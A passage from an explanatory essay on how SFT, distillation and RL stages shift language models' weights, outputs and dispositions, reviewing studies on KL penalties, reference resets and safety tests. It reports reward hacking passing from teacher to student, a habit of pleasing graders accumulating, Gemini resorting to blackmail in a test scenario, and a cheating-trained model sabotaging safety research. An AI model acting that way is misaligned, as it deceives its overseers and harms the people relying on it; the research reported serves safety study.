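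That is a mild outcome for SFT. When the same researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers to general-knowledge questions from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it lost 38.5 points on other tasks. SFT on the arithmetic puzzle lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, the test of everyday requests, from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO on the same puzzle it was 42.0%.

The saved answers probably did less damage because the model that wrote them always stayed close to the student. The early answers closely resemble what the starting model would have written, and the later ones gradually depart from it. SFT on them seems to take the student through the same changes that RL made. If so, a distillation stage can do about as little damage as the RL run it copies.

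R1's recipe meets these conditions only partly. DeepSeek took its 600,000 traces from the end of an RL run, so the data did not lead the student gradually toward the final policy. That run also started from Dev1, while the student was V3-Base, so SFT had to reproduce the effects of both the cold start and the RL in one step. Even if a model forgets little and keeps its scores on other tasks, it can still copy its teacher's tendency to take or avoid shortcuts.

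### Do distilled traces count as RL?

Under the information argument for small updates, SFT counts as imitation. Some proponents make an exception when a company fine-tunes on published chains of thought from a model that another company trained with RL. They think this fine-tuning should count as RL, even though it is imitation in form.

The main reason to count fine-tuning on an RL-trained model's traces as RL is that a reward selected the way of reasoning in those traces, which would not exist without the RL run. If it didn't count, a developer could train a model with RL for 10,000 steps, fine-tune the base model on the RL-trained model's answers and report that the finished model had been through no RL. This reasoning applies at least as strongly within one company, where teacher and student often share a base model and hidden traits pass more easily between them.

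The argument for counting distillation from an RL-trained teacher as imitation starts with how the student is trained. RL rewards a model for anything that passes the check, including exploits nobody foresaw, and the model can keep finding new ones throughout training. Under SFT, the student can copy an exploit that survived the filter, but it isn't rewarded for finding others. It also learns only from successes, whereas GRPO also lowers the probability of failed answers. And the teacher learned much of what a trace contains, from the English to the algebra, from human text, so attributing the whole trace to RL would be as misleading as attributing none of it.

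The first view is stronger on the small-update argument. That argument infers human-like dispositions from imitation of human text, so it loses its basis when the text comes from a model trained with a reward. The second view is right that a student may be less likely than its teacher to look for exploits, which is a good reason to test the student and teacher separately.

A narrower version of the experiment suggested earlier for Dev3 could show how much of a student's change comes from its teacher's RL. DeepSeek could give the same prompts to Dev1 and Dev2, the checkpoints before and after the first RL stage, filter both sets of answers in the same way, and fine-tune a separate copy of V3-Base on each set. Any consistent difference in ability or disposition between the two students would be an effect of that RL stage, passed on through text.

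## How small steps add up when the reference model is replaced

DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference policy every 400 steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports the same schedule for R1's first RL stage. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps therefore divide into 26 segments, and in each one the penalty measured distance only from the model at the start of that segment. For the last 400 steps, the reference was the model from step 10,000, when 96% of the training was already complete.

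On a chart of such a run, the KL climbs for 400 steps, drops to zero when the reference model is replaced, and climbs again. The final KL can be tiny even if the model has moved a long way from V3-Base. R1's second RL stage may have used the same schedule. If so, during its last 400 steps, when DeepSeek added the preference rewards, the penalty measured distance only from the model at step 1,200 or a later one.

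### Repeating a stage with the same reward

The policy that maximises the usual RL objective, with its KL penalty, has a simple form, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

To get it, multiply each response's probability under the reference by exp(*r*/β), then divide by *Z* so that the probabilities sum to one. Now make this policy the new reference and train again with the same reward. The second stage multiplies by the same factor, and after *n* stages

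$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is also the optimum of a single stage with coefficient β/*n*, so ten stages at β = 1 reach the same optimum as one stage at β = 0.1. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove this for language models in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives the same formula for image generators and calls the effect "accumulated tilting".

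Suppose 1% of a model's responses show some behaviour, those responses earn a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 1. Each ideal stage then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by *e*, or about 2.72.

| Stage | Probability of the behaviour afterwards | KL from the previous stage | Sum of stage KLs so far | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
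| 3 | 16.9% | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60.0% | 0.123 | 0.314 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.050 | 0.459 | 3.94 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 0.492 | 4.56 |

Each stage moves the model by at most about 0.12 nats, and the ten distances add up to about 0.49. Yet the final model is about 4.56 nats from the original, more than nine times the sum, which is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A developer who compared each model only with the previous one would see ten small changes, while the behaviour went from rare to nearly universal. If the original model had stayed the reference throughout, the ideal policy would show the behaviour 2.7% of the time, however long the training lasted.

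### Where real runs depart from the ideal

Real runs stop short of this optimum. With R1-Zero's KL coefficient of 0.001, the formula would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰ in the first segment. R1-Zero would then have been almost perfect by step 400 on every training problem it had any realistic chance of solving, but its AIME accuracy was still improving thousands of steps later. Evidently the learning rate and the number of steps determined how fast the model changed, and the penalty did little to restrain rewarded behaviour. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 26 segments made the reward 26 times as powerful.

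Replacing the reference probably mattered more for changes that didn't increase reward. With a fixed reference, the penalty keeps pulling the model back from any drift that doesn't raise reward enough to offset it. At 0.001 per nat, a drift of 1,000 nats per response offsets one point of reward, which is 0.1 nats per token in a 10,000-token answer. The medical RL run described earlier reached 0.071 nats per token in 500 steps, so a long run with long answers could plausibly drift far enough for a fixed penalty to restrain it noticeably. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so it no longer pulls the model back from earlier drift.

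GRPO divides each score by the group's standard deviation. In the example, this is about 0.1 when 1% of answers show the behaviour, so the behaviour counts for about ten times as much. If the groups were large enough to contain it reliably, one ideal GRPO stage at β = 1 would take the behaviour to 99.6% without replacing the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with one fixed reference. If the success rate converges, it settles at a fixed point, and 100% is almost always one of the possible fixed points. A fixed reference can therefore restrain GRPO much less than the plain objective suggests.

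Training may also miss the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the network can't represent the ideal policy exactly, training tends to collapse onto a few correct responses. A network can easily learn to write one particular correct answer, token by token. Suppose the original model was right half the time and gave this answer with probability 10⁻²⁰. The closest policy that is always right is then 0.69 nats from the original, while a model that always gives this one answer is 46 nats away. The collapse is a qualitative prediction, not a measurement, but if replacing the reference model *n* times works like dividing β by *n*, the replacements make it more likely.

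RL only rewards what the model writes, so later stages can reinforce behaviour that would hardly ever have appeared in the first stage. If a behaviour has a probability of 1%, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing it. After three ideal stages, the behaviour's probability is 16.9%, and the chance that a group contains it is 95%. Shu and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case and for the same total number of samples, successively updated models are more likely than the original model to produce a rare rewarded behaviour. The advantage shrinks as real training departs from the ideal, and a behaviour with a starting probability of zero never appears.

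### Steps in one direction and steps in random directions

Bell curves make the geometry easier to see. The KL divergence between two of them with the same width σ and centres a distance *d* apart is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

KL grows with the square of the distance. If each of *n* stages shifts the curve by *d* in the same direction, the total shift is *nd*, and the KL from the start is *n*² times that of one stage. In a space with many dimensions, steps in random directions are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add, and the KL is only about *n* times that of one stage. With 26 steps of one nat each, the KL from the start is 676 nats if the steps all go in the same direction and about 26 if their directions are random.

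Real stages presumably fall somewhere in between. If *c* is the average cosine of the angle between two steps (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular), the total in units of one step is

$$n + n(n-1)\,c$$

With 26 steps and a cosine of 0.1, this comes to 91, of which 65 is due to the slight alignment between steps. A weak common direction therefore matters more in a pipeline with more stages.

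Repeated RL with one reward is the same-direction case. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly an ideal policy moves away from its base. If λ is the total tilt, which is *n*/β after *n* stages, then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_0) = \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}[r]$$

If the variance of the reward stayed constant, the KL would grow as λ², and so as *n*². In the worked example, the variance rises until the behaviour appears in half of all responses, then falls toward zero. The KL therefore grows faster than *n*² at first, and is about eight times as large after two stages as after one. Later it levels off just below 4.61 nats, or ln(1/0.01), because the behaviour already appears in nearly every response and can't become much more common.

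### Whether real stages point the same way

R1-Zero's 26 segments plausibly moved the model in the same direction, because training rewarded correct answers and tags throughout. But the same levelling-off applies. For a problem that V3-Base solved 15.6% of the time, the closest perfect policy is only 1.86 nats away, and once all 16 sampled answers to a question are correct, the question gives GRPO no further learning signal. Lambert shows a GRPO run on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model with no KL penalty. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the KL from the base model rose and then fluctuated. One run is weak evidence, but the KL in this one doesn't appear to grow with the square of the number of steps.

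Developers often change the training to keep a model from levelling off. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum answer length at step 8,200. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, its first in-house reasoning model, using only problems that the current model solved between 10% and 80% of the time. As the model improves, the easiest problems drop out and harder ones come in, so the reward continues to change the model even after it has converged on many individual problems. Microsoft AI also raised the maximum answer length in steps, from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

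Across a whole pipeline, the rewards differ. If each stage starts from the previous one and reaches its optimum, the rewards add up in the exponent:

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{r_k(x,y)}{\beta_k}\Big)$$

When one stage rewards a behaviour and another penalises it, the changes cancel out, at least partly. For example, NVIDIA found that training on strict instructions can lower human-preference scores, which shows that stages can have opposing effects.

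But the sum also shows how a minor habit can spread. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of responses and adds 0.2 to the reward in each of ten stages, with β = 1. It ends up in 6.9% of responses, even though it accounts for no more than about 0.001 nats of KL in any stage. A skill that also starts at 1% but adds 1 to the reward in only one stage ends up at 2.7%. So a behavior that every stage rewards slightly can grow more than one that a single stage rewards heavily, even if no stage was meant to teach it. Persistence could be such a behavior, and so could a habit of looking good to the grader. We can't tell from the formula whether such habits have built up in any model, but a small KL at every stage is no evidence that they haven't.

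Restarting from the base model reduces the accumulated change in behaviour only where the student copies its teacher's outputs imperfectly or a filter removes some of those outputs. Dev3 inherited no weight changes from R1's first RL stage, but a student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same policy as if training had continued, and the tilts would keep adding up.

### ProRL and the reset of the reference

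According to Lambert, when researchers first applied RL from human feedback to language models, they set a target for total drift, measured as KL from the original model. A controller raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered β when the KL was below it. Runs with different random seeds ended up at the same KL.

NVIDIA's prolonged RL (ProRL) replaces the reference model during training. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model through eight successive runs with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001. As training went on, the penalty could dominate the loss and shrink the updates. When progress stalled or test scores fell, the researchers made a recent copy of the model the new reference and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. They argue that a fixed reference can restrict learning by penalising beneficial divergence from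 the base model.

The resets seem to have worked. When the researchers extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply, but training recovered after a reset. Each reset changed both the reference and the optimiser's state, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. The runs also differed in other ways, so the steps didn't all point in exactly the same direction. The third run added instruction-following data, the fourth and fifth penalised answers that didn't end properly, and the eighth allowed longer answers.

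The "base model" in this work is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. The earlier examples of tasks that a small model could solve only after prolonged RL come from the same line of work. Even if RL taught the model something new, the comparison starts from a model that had already learned from the results of R1's training. Some of the gains were also easier to achieve than they appear. The model's scores on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 percentage points, but the starting model had failed even simple algebra and arithmetic tasks partly because it put its answers in a box instead of the tags the checker expected.

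According to *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, repeatedly updating an image generator against a moving reference concentrates it on whatever scores highest, which is a problem if the reward is imperfect. To counter this, the researchers add a second penalty on distance from the original model. When they added it to another RL method that updates its reference, the images had fewer blank white backgrounds and the reward stayed high. They also note that using a moving average of recent models as the reference, instead of the latest one, slows this concentration but doesn't prevent it.

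Language model developers could use two references in the same way. Even those who don't want the penalty could keep the original checkpoint and record the KL divergence from it during training. This would require scoring a sample of responses with one more model.

### Recipes without a KL penalty

Many developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, a set of answers to students' questions, accepts the usual explanation that answer-checking programs are harder to fool than learned reward models, so there is less need to hold back the model being trained. He adds that in his group's work on Tülu 3, models trained with verifiable rewards were good at changing selectively, for example by learning mathematics without getting worse elsewhere.

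| Recipe | KL penalty | Reference policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero and R1's first RL stage | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | Not stated |
| ProRL | 0.0001 | Replaced when progress stalled or scores fell | Keeps training stable and answers varied |
| DAPO, an open recipe from 2025 | None | None | Lets long reasoning chains explore |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | None | None | Faster improvement |
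| TMax, for agents that use a computer terminal | None | None | A small penalty made collapses milder but lowered the reward |
| Kimi K3 | None mentioned | None | Not stated |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | None | None | Not stated |

The reasons for DAPO, GLM-5 and TMax come from Lambert's teaching materials. Developers removed the penalty because it stopped models from moving as far as the reward would take them, not because the models moved too little to need it. Liu and colleagues think the case for removing it is strongest for base models that have had no SFT, because these models have to change a lot to learn to reason at length. Their own starting model could already reason this way, and they found that a small penalty helped keep its outputs from becoming too uniform.

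The limits developers adopted in 2026 serve a different purpose. They restrict the gap between the model in training and the model that generated the samples. Lambert links these limits to long tasks with tools. An agent may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and by then the model in training has been updated. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, these problems were absent in tasks with fewer than five turns and grew worse beyond ten. One solution, DPPO, leaves a token out of the update if the two models' probabilities for it differ too much.

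Microsoft AI discards any response generated by a version of the model more than 40 training steps old. As a control on total drift, this limit is an extreme form of reference replacement, because the current model is compared only with versions from at most 40 steps earlier.

### Soft resets and merging

Some techniques do move a model's weights back toward an earlier checkpoint. Microsoft AI began RL from a checkpoint that had seen no reasoning traces and trained it for so long that runs sometimes collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from shortly before the collapse often failed, because the weights had already picked up the fault many steps earlier. Instead, the developers used what they call self-distillation, a kind of soft reset:

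1. They collected about a million successful reasoning traces from the RL run, mostly from its later stages.
2. They fine-tuned a mid-trained checkpoint on these traces.
3. They resumed RL from the resulting model.

The same procedure was used to carry the results of RL over to a newer mid-trained checkpoint when one became available. Traces from several strong checkpoints worked better than traces from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied.

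A soft reset discards the accumulated weight changes but is meant to keep the behaviour. Microsoft AI found that fine-tuning on a million traces was enough for the new model to match its teacher's performance. Counting only the RL steps since the last reset would therefore greatly underestimate how much RL had shaped the model. The weights may also move far from the mid-trained checkpoint, since the learning rate for the fine-tuning peaked at 17 times the usual rate for RL.

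The procedure does let Microsoft AI filter out traces that show unwanted reward hacking before it trains the next model, which could stop such behaviour from accumulating. How well this works depends on whether the filter detects the behaviour and whether traces that look clean still pass it on, as happened with traits in some of the subliminal-learning experiments. The traces can also lack examples of useful skills. Models lost the ability to handle long texts when the traces came from earlier runs with shorter length limits, so the developers mixed in mid-training data to prevent this.

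Elastic Reset (2023) periodically replaced the model in training with a moving average of its recent weights, then reset the average to the original model. This moves the model back toward where it started instead of moving the reference forward to the model, as ProRL does. Distillation under a KL limit can do something similar, as in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, described earlier. When Chen and colleagues instead tightened the limit during the aggressive first stage, this only lowered the best score the model could reach.

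Averaging the weights of several models, known as merging, also limits how far training moves the model. Suppose four RL runs start from the same checkpoint, and each moves the weights partly in a direction common to all four and partly in a random direction of its own. The average keeps all of the common part, but the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a quarter of their squared length. Merging can therefore reduce random changes specific to one run, including damage from rounding errors. It does not remove a habit that all four runs rewarded, because that habit is in the common part.

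## How much each stage changes weights, outputs and dispositions

A few research groups have taken one model through several stages of training and measured it after each. Those that compared weights found that RL changes them far less than mid-training or SFT does. But in some of these studies, RL changed the model's scores or safety more than the stage before it did, despite changing the weights much less.

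### Distance in weights

Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, mid-trained seven base models on about 27 billion tokens each and then trained most of them with GRPO. For two eight-billion-parameter models, IBM's Granite-3.3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, they compared the weights before and after each stage. Their measure divides the size of the change by the size of the original weights:

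$$\delta = \frac{\|W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}\|_2}{\|W_{\text{old}}\|_2}$$

The table gives the results for Granite. GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions described earlier, and the average covers code, mathematics and science. The RL scores come from RL training on mathematics and code.

| Stage | Starts from | Distance δ | Weights changed by less than 1% | GPQA | Average score |
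|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, with science data | Base | 0.175 | 9.3% | 22.6 → 29.1 | 11.2 → 29.5 |
| Mid-training, without science data | Base | 0.177 | 9.3% | 22.6 → 19.0 | 11.2 → 24.9 |
| RL | Model mid-trained with science | 0.0003 | 95.9% | 29.1 → 52.9 | 29.5 → 41.8 |
| RL | Model mid-trained without science | 0.0003 | 95.8% | 19.0 → 35.5 | 24.9 → 36.2 |

Mid-training moved Granite's weights about 580 times as far as RL did, and Nemotron-H's about 370 times as far.

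Most of that gap probably comes from the training settings. Mid-training took 25,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and RL took 1,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁷. By the earlier rule of thumb, a step changes a weight by about the learning rate, so each mid-training step moved the weights about 100 times as far as an RL step. If the steps point in random directions, the total distance grows with the square root of their number, so 25 times as many steps multiply the distance by 5. Together, these factors predict a gap of about 500 times, close to what the researchers measured. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the low learning rates that developers use to keep RL stable, and is weak evidence about how far a reward could move a model.

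The share of weights that changed is also an imperfect measure of how much the model learned. Mid-training used weight decay, which pulls weights slightly toward zero at every step. At the published settings, this alone would shrink a weight by about 7% over the run, enough to pass the 1% threshold even if the model had learned nothing from the data. The share for RL also depends on the threshold. At 0.1%, RL left 82% of Granite's weights unchanged.

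Runwal and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). They fed the same 200 texts to two checkpoints, averaged the activations over each text and measured how similarly the two models arranged the texts relative to one another. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical. The score between the checkpoints before and after RL was above 0.998 at every layer for encyclopedia articles, web pages and mathematics prompts. The score between the base and mid-trained models fell as low as 0.41, in a late layer of Nemotron-H on mathematics prompts.

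This shows that RL kept the broad organisation that mid-training had produced. But averaging over a text hides changes at individual tokens, and in the token-swapping experiments described earlier, a small fraction of tokens accounted for all of RL's gain. Another limitation is that the models were reading text supplied by the researchers, while RL mainly changes what a model writes.

### Equal distances, different results

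The two versions of mid-trained Granite moved almost equally far from the base model, but in different directions. The cosine between their weight changes was 0.52, an angle of about 59 degrees, so they ended up about 0.172 apart, nearly as far from each other as from the base. Two runs on the same data in a different order would also diverge somewhat, so the science data may not explain all of the difference in direction. After the same RL, one version scored 52.9% on GPQA and the other 35.5%.

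RL widened the gap between the two versions from 10 points to 17, although it trained neither on science. Runwal and colleagues conclude that science data in mid-training prepares a model to benefit from later RL. Mid-training without science may also have hurt the model's science performance. When they ran RL directly on the base model, with science questions included, it finished only about 5 points behind the best-prepared version in science, which implies a GPQA score of around 46%. Granite reached only 35.7% after mid-training and RL that both used mathematics and code. Before RL, that version scored below the 25% that guessing would achieve, so it may not have been giving answers in the expected form.

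Mathematics shows the opposite pattern. RL changed the base model's weights by 0.0004, slightly more than it changed the mid-trained model's. Yet after RL, the base model scored about 37 points lower than the mid-trained model in mathematics and had hardly improved on AIME. Similar-sized weight changes from RL can therefore improve performance a lot or hardly at all, depending on the starting model.

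Nor does the larger step always bring the larger gain. RL supplied about 40% of the improvement in Granite's average score and raised its GPQA score by 24 points, compared with 7 for mid-training. The results on 200 problems from MATH500 differ even more between models:

| Model | Correct answers: base → mid-trained → RL | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 16.9% → 75.5% → 79.5% | 120 → 2,254 → 1,700 |
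| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.6% → 43.1% → 64.6% | 158 → 1,052 → 1,188 |
| Nemotron-H | 66.6% → 61.6% → 83.0% | 452 → 1,928 → 1,780 |

Ranking mid-training and RL by how far they moved Nemotron-H's weights gives the wrong order for their effects on accuracy. Mid-training moved the weights 370 times as far as RL did and lowered the model's score by 5 points, and RL then raised the score by 21 points. Mid-training also made the model's responses four times as long, and RL may have needed that change to succeed.

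### Where the mid-training data came from

Runwal and colleagues list the datasets in their mid-training mix but do not say which models wrote the reasoning traces. There is good reason to suspect that RL-trained models wrote them. Three of the datasets come from Open-R1, a project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. For another, the researchers kept only code solutions that QwQ, Alibaba's RL-trained model, had marked correct. After mid-training, Granite opens a mathematics answer with "Okay, let's see" and rechecks its result after a "Wait", much as R1-style models do.

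Some of the replies in the chat data certainly came from a model trained with RL. The researchers kept only the WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 had written the replies, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RL from human feedback.

Some of the 0.175 distance therefore comes from learning to write like models that RL had already shaped, rather than from imitating human text, so 0.0003 isn't RL's entire contribution. It's unclear how much of the distance comes from those models, because the mix also contained a lot of ordinary web text and code.

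### When SFT leaves RL little room

RL may also move the weights only a little because an earlier stage has made the model hard to change. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model EvoLM-4B on mathematics solutions, then ran RL from two checkpoints from that run, one that had seen the data twice and one that had seen it 32 times.

| SFT checkpoint | Training loss | Entropy per token | MATH500, one attempt | Extra problems solved with several attempts |
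|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little SFT | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| 2 passes | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| 32 passes | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread across possible next tokens. After 32 passes it was close to zero, so the model nearly always produced the same output. The additional 30 passes moved some weights very far from the base model but raised the score by only 0.6 points.

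RL changed the weights much less than SFT had. It changed them even less after 32 passes of SFT than after two, and improved the model less, even though the gradients were larger. Larger gradients can move the weights less if they keep pointing in different directions, and the usual optimisers largely cancel out gradient size. GRPO also has little to compare when a model hardly varies its answers.

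In this experiment, the RL step was small partly because SFT had fixed the model's behaviour so firmly that RL could not shift it. Averaging the over-trained weights with those of the base model, and resetting the neurons that contributed most to the model's overconfidence, allowed RL to improve it again. A small RL step is therefore not always a sign that the method is gentle or that a good solution is nearby. The result also complicates the small-update argument, because RL preserved a model that heavy SFT had already moved a long way from the pretrained one.

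### Changes in outputs

Tests of the four public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B show a similar division between the stages, with most of the improvement coming from SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested each checkpoint 400 times on recalling information from earlier in a prompt. The base model failed 194 times, the SFT model 58, the DPO model 49 and the final RL model 48. The researchers also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to identify the relevant information from a model's activations. Their accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.95 with SFT and then levelled off.

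RL alone had a different effect when it was used to teach coding to an Olmo 3 base model. Over 2,400 steps, the model's recall on a harder version of the task fell from 59% to 51%, while the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend. The stability of representations, which CKA also measures, therefore does not guarantee stable behaviour.

Recall, entropy and pass rates do not measure how far a model's outputs have moved overall from the base model's. Measuring that would require computing the KL divergence between the two models after every stage, on the same prompts and in both directions. Part of the divergence summed over a whole response would come from longer answers and a new format.

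### Values across SFT and preference training

Research on dispositions is more relevant to the small-update argument. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models expressed during post-training. They began with base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o then classified five answers per question as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

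SFT changed these opinions early and by a lot. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 3B on WildChat, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and peaked within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. The training data explain the difference, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

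Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is neutral because GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral, refusal-like replies, wrote many of its answers. If so, the values learned in SFT came partly from another post-trained model.

They then trained the SFT checkpoints further with three kinds of preference training: PPO, an RL method with a separate reward model; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. They describe the changes as minimal, which fits many of their figures but not all. On climate change, support rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, not far below the largest SFT effects.

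The changes were mostly small partly because the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets express similar values and differ mainly in style. To test this, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive responses were preferred, DPO raised Llama-3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15, and PPO left it unchanged.

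PPO is the only one of these three methods that trains on the model's own fresh samples, so this result favours the small-update argument. However, the result depends on the KL penalty that tied PPO to the SFT checkpoint, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes in values. The result is therefore a poor guide to recipes that have dropped the penalty. It also measures closeness to the SFT model, whose values had already moved away from the base model's.

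### Gemini's safety behaviour and its teachers

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for much larger models. The researchers applied Gemini's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through the remaining stages. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 prompts from real users. The two versions of each model scored very similarly on every test.

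The researchers did not expect this result, and they caution that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. It is strong evidence that the later stages, including RL, changed these particular behaviours little. But the comparison starts after SFT, and a follow-up experiment suggests that SFT passes on traits from whichever model wrote the training examples.

For Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, the researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. They kept the prompts the same and changed only the author of the responses:

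- Olmo 3's original responses came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- In three other versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote them.

Gemini often refuses to believe that the year is 2026, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived office scenario. After SFT, student models showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the training responses, but the traits largely disappeared when Olmo had written them. With the other teachers, students' scores also tended to follow the teacher's, though students blackmailed more often than their teachers and doubted the date less. A third trait, expressing distress when the model is repeatedly told it is wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

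About 7% of the prompts drew a response that mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the roughly 5% of prompts that involved role play. Apparently the model still learned the trait from the remaining Gemini responses unless other examples trained it to behave differently.

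The researchers point out that once a teacher has a behaviour, for example through RL, passing it on to later models is fairly easy. RL may therefore add little to Gemini's safety behaviour after SFT because SFT has already copied what previous models learned, some of it through RL. The two reports don't establish that this happened, but the possibility makes the similarity between the SFT-only and production models much weaker evidence that RL plays a small part in the whole process.

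### Safety tests from different starting points

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B with harmful requests from two benchmarks. Another model judged whether each final answer gave real help with the request. The table shows the percentage that did.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
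|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 |

The final Instruct model is far safer than the base model on both tests, but it gives unsafe answers twice as often as its own SFT checkpoint on AILuminate. Both comparisons are correct, and someone who reported only one could claim either that post-training made the model safer or that its later stages made it less safe. The later stages also partly offset each other, since DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench.

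The same family includes five models trained with RL directly from the same base model, each on different tasks. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were 10.3% for instruction-following, 20.2% for a mixture of tasks, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general requests. Some of this 45-point spread may reflect ability rather than caution, because a model that writes a useless answer to a harmful request counts as safe. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL leaves a base model's behaviour roughly unchanged.

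Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode, which doesn't change the weights, raised its unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the increase in the largest model was small enough to be due to chance. Safety scores for two checkpoints are therefore comparable only if both were tested in the same mode.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, make the best case that RLVR preserves safety. They tested six RL-trained Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts and compared each with the checkpoint RL started from. Three of those checkpoints were base models and three were instruction-tuned. Safety stayed about the same or improved. In contrast, two models trained by SFT on reasoning traces, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker, became less safe than the instruction-tuned model they started from.

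Their theory explains when this should happen. Suppose the model chooses among lines of reasoning, where *g* is the chance that a line leads to a correct answer and *s* the chance that it is safe. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the change in safety is at most

$$\frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(s,\; e^{g/\beta}\big)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

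If safe and unsafe lines of reasoning succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and RL doesn't change safety. Equal success rates are plausible for school mathematics, on which Cho and colleagues trained their own models, but not in the earlier programming example, where most passing answers had exploited the tests.

There is also a proven worst-case limit on how much RL can change safety, but it is often too loose to help. If RL keeps only the correct answers of a model that was right with probability *P*, the limit is $\sqrt{1/P - 1}$. At a pass rate of 90%, safety could change by up to 33 percentage points. At 50% or less, the limit is 100 points or more, so it doesn't rule out any change.

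The theory also treats each prompt separately, so a reward for mathematics would not change the ideal policy's answers to harmful requests. But a real network uses the same weights for both, so training on one kind of prompt can alter its behaviour on another.

### Misalignment from learning to cheat

Reward hacking provides the most dramatic case. As the earlier discussion of persona selection mentioned, Anthropic found that training a model to cheat on coding tasks also made it sabotage safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this kind of effect with a public model and a very short run:

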